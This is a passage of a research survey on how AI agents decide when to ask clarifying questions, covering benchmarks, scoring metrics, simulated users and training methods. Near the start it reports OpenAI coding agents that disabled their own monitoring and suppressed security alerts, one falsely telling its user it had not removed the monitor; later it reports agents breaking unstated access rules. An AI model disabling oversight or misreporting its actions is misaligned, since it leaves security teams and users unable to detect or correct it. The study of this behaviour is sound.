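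The two companies agree on oversight more than their styles suggest. The new Spec has a section on remaining open to correction and shutdown. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and this priority should not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgment. That directly addresses the weakness of the off-switch game, at least on paper. Training a model to hold to it is a separate problem, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases.

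### Agents that took instructions for permission

Nine days before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI published an account of two of its agents going wrong in this way. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both were doing internal coding work and that both weakened systems OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. One had been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to suppress automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new setting and removed its monitoring so that it would match a reference version.

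Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they recognised that there was a decision to make. They then treated instructions about something else as permission. An instruction not to send chat messages during a search might, at a stretch, support a guess about what the programmer would want done with alerts, but it doesn't authorise an agent to decide. The programmer may not have been able to authorise that anyway, since the alerts were there for the security team.

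OpenAI doesn't yet have an explanation it finds satisfying. The agents may have pushed too hard to finish the job, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Two detailed cases can't show which explanation is right or how common the behaviour is.

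The second agent also falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. A user can object to an assumption only after finding out about it, so something other than the agent has to record actions like these.

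## Measuring whether a model asks at the right times

To find out how often agents guess when they should ask, researchers build tests in which they know exactly what a request leaves out.

### How a test is built

Researchers usually take a task that a model can already do and remove a detail from the request. A full dinner request might specify Thai food for ten on Friday, no nuts, and at most $300. One version of the test omits the nut restriction, another omits the budget, and a third keeps every detail. If the model succeeds with the full request and fails with a shorter one, the missing detail is the likely cause. In most tests, a person or a simulated user knows the missing detail and supplies it if the model asks.

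Early tests of this kind include Qulac (2019), for web searches, and AmbigQA (2020), for factual questions with several possible answers. Both involved short exchanges in which a clarifying question would delay very little work.

Removing words from a request doesn't always create a gap. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, which is a different but complete task. To catch such cases, they ran agents several times on each shortened task. They called a gap critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 had critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps, 15 had benign gaps, and 18 had become new tasks. The finished benchmark has 285 shortened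 tasks, drawn from office work, programming and the use of software tools.

Some gaps in a request become apparent only once work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps added by trained annotators. For example, one database request is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never completed it without asking and at least one model usually completed it when given all the answers. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent with just the written request. An agent that had to ask all its questions at the start would miss most of the gaps.

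Artificial gaps in requests may not resemble the ones people leave, so in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began with real requests. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent that searches the literature and writes reports, and they reworded any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. This was most often a limit on the scope, such as a period or place (45 percent), followed by a precise technical term (37 percent) and a preference about the answer (33 percent). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. The sample of three people is small, but their rewording shows what information they had left out and later found they needed.

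### Why the ask rate misleads

Suppose researchers test four models on 100 tasks. Fifty are vague, meaning that they leave out something that matters, and 50 are complete. Each model asks at most one question per task. It succeeds 90 percent of the time when it has the information it needs and 20 percent of the time when it has to guess. These counts are invented:

| Model | Asks on 50 vague tasks | Asks on 50 complete tasks | Ask rate, all tasks | Success | Success minus 10 points per question |
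|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 50 | 50 | 100% | 90% | 80 |
| Asks when needed | 50 | 0 | 50% | 90% | 85 |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% | 72.5% | 67.5 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0% | 55% | 55 |

A test with only vague tasks can't distinguish a model that always asks from one that asks only when needed, because both ask every time. Adding tasks that leave nothing unclear separates them. But the overall ask rate still doesn't measure judgment, because a model that asks only when needed can have the same rate as one that asks at random.

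A test needs to report both the share of vague tasks on which the model asks (correct asking) and the share of complete tasks on which it doesn't (correct silence). A model that asks only when needed scores 100 percent on both, while a model that decides by coin toss scores 50 percent on both.

Even these measures give credit for a useless question. If the dinner request omits an allergy and the assistant asks about napkins, it has asked on a vague task. Trinh and colleagues therefore count recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. They combine the two as

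Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that covers four of five gaps with five questions has 80 percent recall and 80 percent precision, so it scores 80 percent. If it covers the same four gaps by asking 50 questions, its precision falls to 8 percent and its score to 14.5 percent.

Ask-F1 weights every gap equally, so missing the allergy counts no more than missing the cuisine. It can also rank models differently than task completion does. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks of the four models tested but had the lowest Ask-F1, at 30 percent.

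Success is easiest to interpret beside the model's results on the complete task. The share of the loss that questions recover is

recovery = (success with questions − success when guessing) ÷ (success on complete tasks − success when guessing)

On short tasks with software tools, Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100 percent of the tasks with complete instructions. With shortened instructions, it solved 47 percent without asking and 78 percent when it could ask, recovering 31 of the 53 points lost, or 58 percent. That may understate the recovery, because the researchers kept only tasks that this model and two others had already solved. They chose the programming tasks by a similar rule, and the models used for that selection scored between 88 and 96 percent on them with complete instructions.

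Success also has to be weighed against the number of questions. The last column of the invented table subtracts 10 points for each question per task, which puts the model that asks when needed ahead of the one that always asks. If the penalty were more than 70 points, the model that never asks would score highest. Since the right penalty depends on the user, a test should report success and questions per task separately so that readers can apply their own.

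Average scores can also hide which users get the bad guesses. For example, an assistant that always orders the dinner most people want will be wrong for users with unusual tastes. A test can show this only if it reports results for those users separately. The benchmarks discussed here don't, because most of the details they withhold have the same right answer for every user.

### Agents that finish the work but break a rule

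In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different gaps in the same tasks. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six had a goal, context or rule about what the agent was allowed to do that was either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

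They scored completion separately from compliance with the rules in the complete version, and a run succeeded only if it passed both checks:

| Version of the task | Completed | Followed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rule ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rule missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

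The agents left most of the work unfinished when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. They finished as often as usual when the rule was missing, but they broke the rule in every finished run, so checking only whether the work was done would not have revealed the problem.

It is harsh to judge an agent by a rule nobody told it, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents tools for breaking the rules. The zero result therefore doesn't show how often agents overstep in everyday use. But many of the rules concerned access to protected information, and an agent might be expected to check before accessing it.

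The agents received no reply when they asked, so stopping to ask could leave a task unfinished. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised estimated success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the rule was missing. Judging by these figures, agents asked in only about one in twenty runs with a missing rule. The method favors the agents because it assumes that the reply to a single question would supply everything the request left out.

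How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A model's published ask rate may therefore not hold when a developer uses the model in a different product.

### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

A missing detail can also spoil a report without leaving any visible sign. Wen and colleagues gave shortened research questions to three agents and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they removed all the kinds of detail they had identified, the results ranged as follows across the three benchmarks:

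| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Answers scored 26 to 65 percent lower when the questions were incomplete, judged against what the complete questions asked for. In the tests that checked citations, the cited sources still supported the claims about as often as before. One complete question asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer concentrated on bleeding in the lungs, a mistake that a reader would not have found by checking every citation. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

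In three of the four kinds of shortened question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This is poor evidence against stating assumptions, because agents probably state them when the gap is large, and a large gap would have damaged the answer anyway. The test also ended with the report, so nobody could correct an assumption, and the chance to correct it is the main reason for stating one.

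### Counting questions against what they bring

In Trinh and colleagues' tests, models that could ask for missing information still did far worse than when they had it from the start. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks with complete information, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to find the gaps and ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85 percent to 1–9 percent. Part of the drop comes from the test design, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently finds each of four gaps 60 percent of the time finds all four only 13 percent of the time.

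The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59 percent of them, but nearly two thirds of its questions addressed no gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Pu and colleagues' results show why it is risky to conclude from one kind of task that a model asks too much. On the short tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent, but being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's extra questions don't seem to have helped. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 benefited from asking more often. It asked in 81 percent of runs and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Sonnet asked in only 11 percent and stayed at 79 percent.

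The study also measured gain per question, but a model can do well on this measure by asking a few obviously useful questions and guessing the rest. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the three sets of tasks. This was on the office tasks, where it asked in 18 percent of runs and gained only 4.8 points.

It is more useful to know what the next question adds. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet different things about the user and measured its partial progress on the tool tasks over 300 runs:

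| What Sonnet was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting at the screen to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Sonnet asked 62 more questions when told nothing about the user's availability than when told the user was busy, and it scored 6.6 points higher. When told the user was waiting at the screen, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. A designer who knows roughly how much a question burdens a user can use such figures to decide how many questions the agent should ask. The agent also chose sensibly which questions to drop. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on tasks with a critical gap when the user was waiting, and 0.22 on tasks with a benign gap when the user was busy.

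In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how quickly agents recover the details missing from a request. They wrote three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems and scripted replies for a simulated user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing technical details, after an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 percent after 2.4. CodeLlama-70B also looks quick at 1.6 turns, but it recovered only 39 percent, and the average excludes the details it never recovered.

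To correct for this, Li and colleagues give each detail a credit of

1 ÷ log₂(t + 1)

where t is the turn in which the agent recovers it. A detail recovered in the first turn earns 1, one in the second turn earns 0.63, one in the third earns 0.5, and one that the agent never recovers earns nothing. Averaged over all the missing details, GPT5-Coder scores 0.72 and CodeLlama-70B 0.28. The eleven agents they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking matters less now than the method. Because every request was vague and the instructions encouraged questions, the test can't show whether an agent knows when to stay silent.

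An agent scores higher on this measure if it puts several questions into one message. Pu and colleagues used a language model to check agents' questions for faults, and the fault it flagged most often was poor quality, mainly because agents had combined several questions. The same message could therefore raise an agent's score in one test and count as a fault in the other. Researchers didn't ask people in either test whether they preferred combined or separate questions.

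### Gaps that the user can't fill

In the tasks of Liu and colleagues, the user can't fill the gaps, but the agent can fill them from the project. A test that gives credit only for asking wouldn't measure whether an agent fills gaps like these.

The agents could submit their work on these tasks up to four times. After each failure, a simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice. GPT-5.6-Sol fully succeeded on 64 percent of tasks when given complete instructions. When given partial instructions, it succeeded on 11 percent at the first attempt and on 30 percent after four. By their next submission, the leading models had fixed 37 to 59 percent of the problems the user reported, but they fixed no more than 18 percent of the remaining problems before the user mentioned them.

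Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failures and found that the agent had mishandled available evidence in 72. In 21 of those 72, the agent's own test run had shown the problem, but the agent didn't fix it. Asking the user more questions would have done little to help such an agent. A good test of judgment would therefore include some missing information that the user can supply, some that the agent can find by looking, and some that doesn't matter.

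### Whether models ask about facts that would change the plan

The napkin question showed that an answer can remove uncertainty without improving the result. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark built around this distinction. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending sweets. The agent gets a request and some incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a simulation, knows what has changed today.

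In one task, the records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today's deadline is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. That sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not the agent knows it. Tang and colleagues call this kind of fact a twin. The benchmark has 131 facts that change the best plan and 95 twins.

A mathematical solver determines which facts matter. It gives each plan x a loss ℓ, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out (or one at least that bad). For a hidden fact h, it calculates

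Δ(h) = min_x max{ℓ(x if h is false), ℓ(x if h is true)}

An agent that doesn't know whether h is true can choose the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and Δ is the loss in that outcome. If one plan is best either way, Δ is zero. Value of information is also zero when knowing h wouldn't change the choice of plan, but it weights the possibilities by their probability, whereas Δ depends only on the worst case and so needs no prior.

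A fact can matter to the user without changing the plan. In the blending task, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so Δ is zero. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

Tang and colleagues tested four recent models with a simulated operator. Each could receive up to 15 messages from the operator and revise a rejected plan twice. The main score comes from the first plan, before the agent has any feedback:

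| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Average loss, first plan | Average loss when given all the facts | Facts that matter, learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

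The models could plan well when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they hadn't learned. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. The operator volunteered some of these. Counting only those that a question targeted, the three models learned 36 to 39 percent of the facts that mattered and 27 to 31 percent of the twins.

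On 17 larger tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the twins. Despite asking often, it had trouble identifying which of many vehicles, flights or clients to ask about.

Tang and colleagues conclude that models learn the facts that matter only slightly more often than the twins. The results support this, but they don't measure how much better a perfect questioner would do. An agent has to choose its question before it knows the answer, so even an excellent questioner would learn some twins. Vehicle 2's return at 10:40 changes nothing, but asking could still have been sensible because a return at 9:00 might have changed the whole plan. Likewise, asking ten colleagues about allergies is right even if none of them has one. Tang and colleagues suggest using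 the solver to choose an agent's questions, which would give a useful standard for comparison, but they haven't tested this yet. The difference is also uncertain because each task was run only once. The 95 percent interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is 42 to 63 percent for facts that matter and 30 to 53 percent for twins.

Under the rules, the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent gets no useful reply to the question most people would try first, "Has anything changed today?" Without this rule, an agent could collect every fact at once and the test would be pointless. But a real dispatcher would probably answer that question, so the first plans may be worse than the same models would produce in real use.

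Scores for the final plan hide most of the differences in how models ask. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash began with average losses between 0.60 and 0.82, but ended between 0.42 and 0.45 after the operator rejected their mistakes. Even GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, so it can improve its plan without having recognised the gap itself. In real use, a mistake may go unnoticed until a delivery fails to arrive.

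### How simulated users distort the scores

When a test lets agents ask questions, their scores can depend on who answers. To compare simulated users with people, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They then replaced the participants with a language model given simple instructions and the same facts.

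People and the uncalibrated simulator differed most after the agent had proposed a wrong plan. In 43 percent of their replies, people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, often saying only that it was wrong. The simulator left the fact out in 7 percent. In the dinner example, a person might write "That menu won't work", while the simulator would add that someone on the team can't eat nuts, so the agent would learn about the allergy without having to ask.

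A published score that counts only the final result may therefore credit the agent with information that a real user wouldn't have volunteered. Tang and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in which simulated users were too cooperative and made agents look more successful than they were with people. In their own experiment, however, the effect was less simple:

| | People | Uncalibrated simulator | Calibrated simulator |
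|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Final plans that were the best possible | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Average loss, final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The final plans were about equally good with all three, and the small differences could be due to chance. The agent could still ask questions after a rejection, which may be why it recovered nearly as well with people who explained less. For the first plans, the bias was in the opposite direction. When the agent worked with the uncalibrated simulator, 49 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 33 percent when it worked with people. No fixed correction can convert a simulator score into the score an agent would get with people, because even the direction of the bias can depend on when the test scores the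 agent.

The participants weren't typical users either. They worked from notes on an unfamiliar task, could see whether each plan would fail, and had instructions to answer only specific questions. Those instructions may have encouraged them to reject a plan without explaining why. The simulator followed the same rule, so the contrast between 43 and 7 percent is still informative. But real dispatchers, who need their vans back, might explain more.

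The calibrated simulator imitates the participants in stages. A program first picks a reaction to the plan, such as accepting it, rejecting it or giving a hint, at the rates observed in people. A language model then selects the facts to reveal and writes a reply of realistic length. *JumpStarter* (2024) describes a similar approach for a planning tool, based on 16 recorded sessions. People in those sessions accepted every overall outline but saved only 75 percent of the drafts, so a simulator that approved everything would have accepted drafts too often.

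A simulator can match users' average behaviour without reproducing individual users. Suppose half of users always explain what is wrong and half never do. A simulator that gives an explanation at random half the time matches that average, but an agent will usually get an explanation from it within two or three attempts, while half of the real users will never give one. Tang and colleagues' calibrated simulator keeps no profile of individual participants, so it can't be used to test how an agent handles a consistently curt user.

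Other benchmarks use stricter simulators. The one in Trinh and colleagues' tests gives the missing information only if a question matches a registered gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. This makes results easy to repeat, but a human colleague who got a slightly misdirected question would often guess what information the agent needed. Liu and colleagues checked 150 of their simulator's replies by hand, and 96 percent revealed exactly what the user was supposed to know. The check shows that the simulator didn't give away the answers, but not whether people would have replied the same way. Success rates measured with a helpful simulator are hard to compare with those measured with a strict one.

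### What hardly anyone measures

Most of these tests hide facts, such as a return time, a file's location or an access rule. Facts are easy to score because each has a right answer, while matters of taste often don't. To test real preferences, researchers would need to have people request things they will use, then compare how satisfied those people are when the assistant asks and when it guesses. Wen and colleagues took their gaps from the work of researchers, but scored the answers against the benchmarks' standards, not by whether those researchers could use them.

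The tests also end too soon to measure how people feel about an assistant after weeks of use. After many questions, a person may start to answer carelessly or stop delegating, which a simulated user doesn't do. One question about spending limits might also make twenty later questions unnecessary, but a test that ends after one task measures only the burden of answering it. A month-long trial with the same people could record how many questions they answered, how often they corrected the assistant, and which tasks they went back to doing themselves.

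Hardly any test records whether the user noticed a silent guess. Suppose two assistants each guess wrong on ten dinners out of a hundred. Users of one assistant catch nine of the mistakes before the restaurant starts cooking, and users of the other catch one. A benchmark that compares each order with the user's hidden preferences gives both assistants the same score, although one causes a single wrong dinner and the other causes nine. To measure the difference, researchers could adapt Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which people often accepted recommendations with planted mistakes. They could give people the finished work and record how often the guess is found before it takes effect. They could start with the AM-Bench tasks that have missing rules, because agents completed as much of the work on those tasks as they did when no rules were missing.

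## Training a model to ask when it should

The models in these tests often asked too little, too late or about the wrong things. A developer can instruct a model to ask more, but then it tends to ask whether or not it needs to. Training can do better if it rewards asking when needed, but the usual kind of training rewards answering.

### Why preference training discourages questions

The people whose ratings train a model usually compare single replies. Suppose a rater reads the request for Friday's dinner and two replies. One is a complete Thai menu with prices, and the other asks whether anyone has an allergy. The menu looks finished, while the question still needs an answer, and the rater can't see how the dinner would turn out after either reply. The rater may therefore choose the menu even if the question would have led to a better dinner.

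Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. There is some support for this idea. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Shaikh and others that linked training on people's ratings to fewer follow-up questions.

Pooling the ratings could discourage questions even if raters did not favor replies that look finished. If 80 percent of raters want Thai food, the Thai menu gives them what they want immediately, so they have no reason to prefer a question. Raters then choose the menu over the question about 80 percent of the time, even though asking would have led to the right dinner for all of them.

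### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed rating a model's response only after the conversation has continued. They used factual questions to which annotators had given different correct answers, often because they read the question differently. For each question, they created one simulated user per answer. The model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question according to its own reading, and the model then gave that user a final answer. They scored each clarifying question by the share of users who received the answer they expected. They scored the direct answer the same way and let it win ties, so that the model would not learn to ask when asking added nothing.

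They trained three small models to prefer the higher-scoring responses. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. The answer score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of expected answers that the system gave with the share of its answers that were expected.

| System | Replies per request | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, after training on example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
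| Always asks, after further training on ratings of single replies | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, after further training on the later answers | 2 | 36.5 |
| Decides whether to ask, after training on the later answers | 1.57 | 29.1 |

The third row shows the results of using a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. This reward model was little help in telling good questions from bad ones. The results with the other two models were similarly mixed or smaller than those from judging the later answers.

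Asking also raised scores on questions with only one answer, where there should be little ambiguity to clear up. The simulated user knew the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers threw out replies that stated the answer. Some of the benefit in the table may therefore come from the simulated user knowing more than a real user would.

The model was much worse at deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, its choices between asking and answering agreed with human judgments of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices made at the same rate. It did better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without help, which is a useful skill for an assistant but different from noticing that the user might mean something else.

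### From better questions to whole conversations

Earlier in 2024, Andukuri and colleagues had trained a model on questions about personal preferences. They gave a simulated user a character, such as a woman who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn, and an everyday task. GPT-4, which could see the character, wrote an ideal answer for that person. The model being trained couldn't see the character and had up to three turns to find out about it. For each of many pairs of task and character, it held ten conversations, and the researchers kept the one that maximised

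log P(ideal answer | task, conversation)

The researchers scored each conversation by the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to the ideal answer after reading it. They trained the model on the conversations they had kept and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks.

Two variants of the training failed. Training the model only on the questions made it forget how to answer, and it kept asking. Adding GPT-4's ideal answers to the training made it invent facts about the user, because those answers drew on details that had never come up in the conversation. The version that worked learned from its own answers instead.

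Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to use what the user said, rather than from asking good questions. When the original model received the trained model's conversations and wrote the answers itself, its win rate never rose above 57 percent.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the reward to a whole conversation. To score a reply, they let a simulated user and the model continue for a few more turns and averaged the results. Each conversation earned

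R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

where length is the number of tokens, λ sets how heavily to charge for them, and a language model grades interactivity from 0 to 1. The task was to write a document, a program or the solution to a mathematics problem. The trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did 18.5 percent better on the tasks than the best untrained alternative. That alternative was the same model with an instruction to ask questions, which helped a little but also led it to ask when nothing was unclear.

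In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut time spent by 10.4 percent. These results are better evidence than the 46.3 percent improvement in interactivity, because the training rewarded interactivity directly. The reward combines several aims, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from clarifying questions and how much from suggestions, shorter replies or a friendlier manner.

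### Hiding details and counting how many come back

M R and colleagues designed a narrower reward, which makes it easier to see what the model learned. They worked with requests for images, and their method has five steps:

1. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into 20 to 45 separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is a tree present in the scene?"
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, picking important ones more often, and a model rewrites the rest as a short request. In one case, the request mentions a yellow caution sign and two birds on a light pole. It leaves out the horse and buggy pictured on the sign, along with seven other details.
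3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail without knowing how many there are. A simulated user answers from the full description, with instructions not to volunteer anything.
4. The assistant writes the description from which an image generator will work. A judge checks it for the hidden details, and the reward is the share that it contains.
5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request. Training makes the attempts that scored above the average for that request more likely, and those below it less likely.

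The last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Suppose four attempts at a request with eight hidden details recover two, four, four and six of them. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the average is 0.5. Training makes the first attempt less likely because it scored below the average, and the last more likely because it scored above. The other two have no effect. Comparing attempts with the average also keeps easy guesses from dominating. If the request makes a blue sky easy to guess, nearly every attempt will include one, so it will raise the average without favouring any particular question.

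On 78 new requests, with a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained model 13.6 percent. The improvement therefore came from the trained model's questions and its use of the answers, not from better guesses about what people leave out.

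Training did not teach the models when to stop asking, because the number of questions was fixed. When the trained models could decide for themselves, with a limit of twice as many questions as there were hidden details, they generally asked fewer questions than before, and their recovery of those details fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The untrained model rarely asked at all when it had the choice.

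The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who might quit at any point and answered about two thirds of the questions on average. They hoped it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. In tests with impatient users, though, this version recovered 65.9 percent of the details and the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1 percent. This may be partly because the reward counted every detail equally, so the model had little reason to ask about the horse and buggy before asking about a tree.

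### What people did with the trained assistant

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. In each of six rounds, participants saw a different photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. They wrote a request, answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to fifteen, and then received one image. Each participant worked with the trained assistant in half of the rounds and the untrained one in the other half.

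| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With the trained assistant, people got closer to the photograph with fewer answers and in less time. A program computes the similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1, so the improvements are small. They show that the trained assistant did better, but not that a person looking at the two images would have noticed or cared about the difference.

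Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The untrained assistant might ask what colour the lanterns were, while the trained one asked what details to include in the background. Participants gave fewer hedged replies to the trained assistant's questions and described more of what they saw.

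Both assistants kept asking questions until the participant stopped them, so the drop from 4.90 answers to 2.81 shows that participants stopped sooner, not that the assistant had learned to ask fewer questions. They may have stopped because they felt the assistant knew what it needed, as the researchers favour, or because the longer questions were more tiring. The researchers suggest building later simulated users whose patience depends on how much they still have to convey.

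Participants could also look at the photograph throughout. The user ordering dinner has no picture to consult, which makes a broad question like "What should the menu include?" harder to answer.

### Rewarding fewer questions in software tasks

Someone who reports a software fault can't answer every question a programmer might ask, so Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which information helps and which questions users can answer. They removed different kinds of information from 500 reports of real programming faults and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. It fixed 23.7 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent of the complete reports. They used the pattern of failures to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. A description of the error, such as the message on the screen, seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to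 rank the different kinds.

Running the agent to the end for every question the model tried would have taken too much computation, so they rewarded qualities of the questions instead. Their system, CLARITI, writes a set of questions before the agent starts work. The reward for a set is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers the report doesn't already contain;
- the share that are specific to this report and different from one another;
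- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the complete report contains the answer;
- the average importance of the information the questions ask for.

A set of questions that scores too low on an early item gets no reward and no credit for the later ones. The order matters because a model could otherwise earn the third score easily by asking for information already in the report. If a report says that a program stopped with exit code 1, the user can certainly answer "What exit code does the program return?" Without the second score, the model asked questions that suit almost any report, such as which version the user has. Without the third, it asked about the program's internal workings, which users can't see.

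| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the score for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the score for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking about 40 percent fewer questions. Their results differed by 1.2 percentage points, or three faults out of 250. CLARITI runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model would have. Of its questions, 26 percent were about the error itself, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

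The reward doesn't penalize questions directly, but it still favors stopping early. Its scores are shares and averages, so a good extra question adds nothing and a poor one lowers them. Even so, only about 37 percent of CLARITI's questions asked for something in the complete report, almost the same share as for GPT-5. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a simulated user who knew only what was in the report, and a real user might have known some of the other answers.

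### Comparing a question with going ahead

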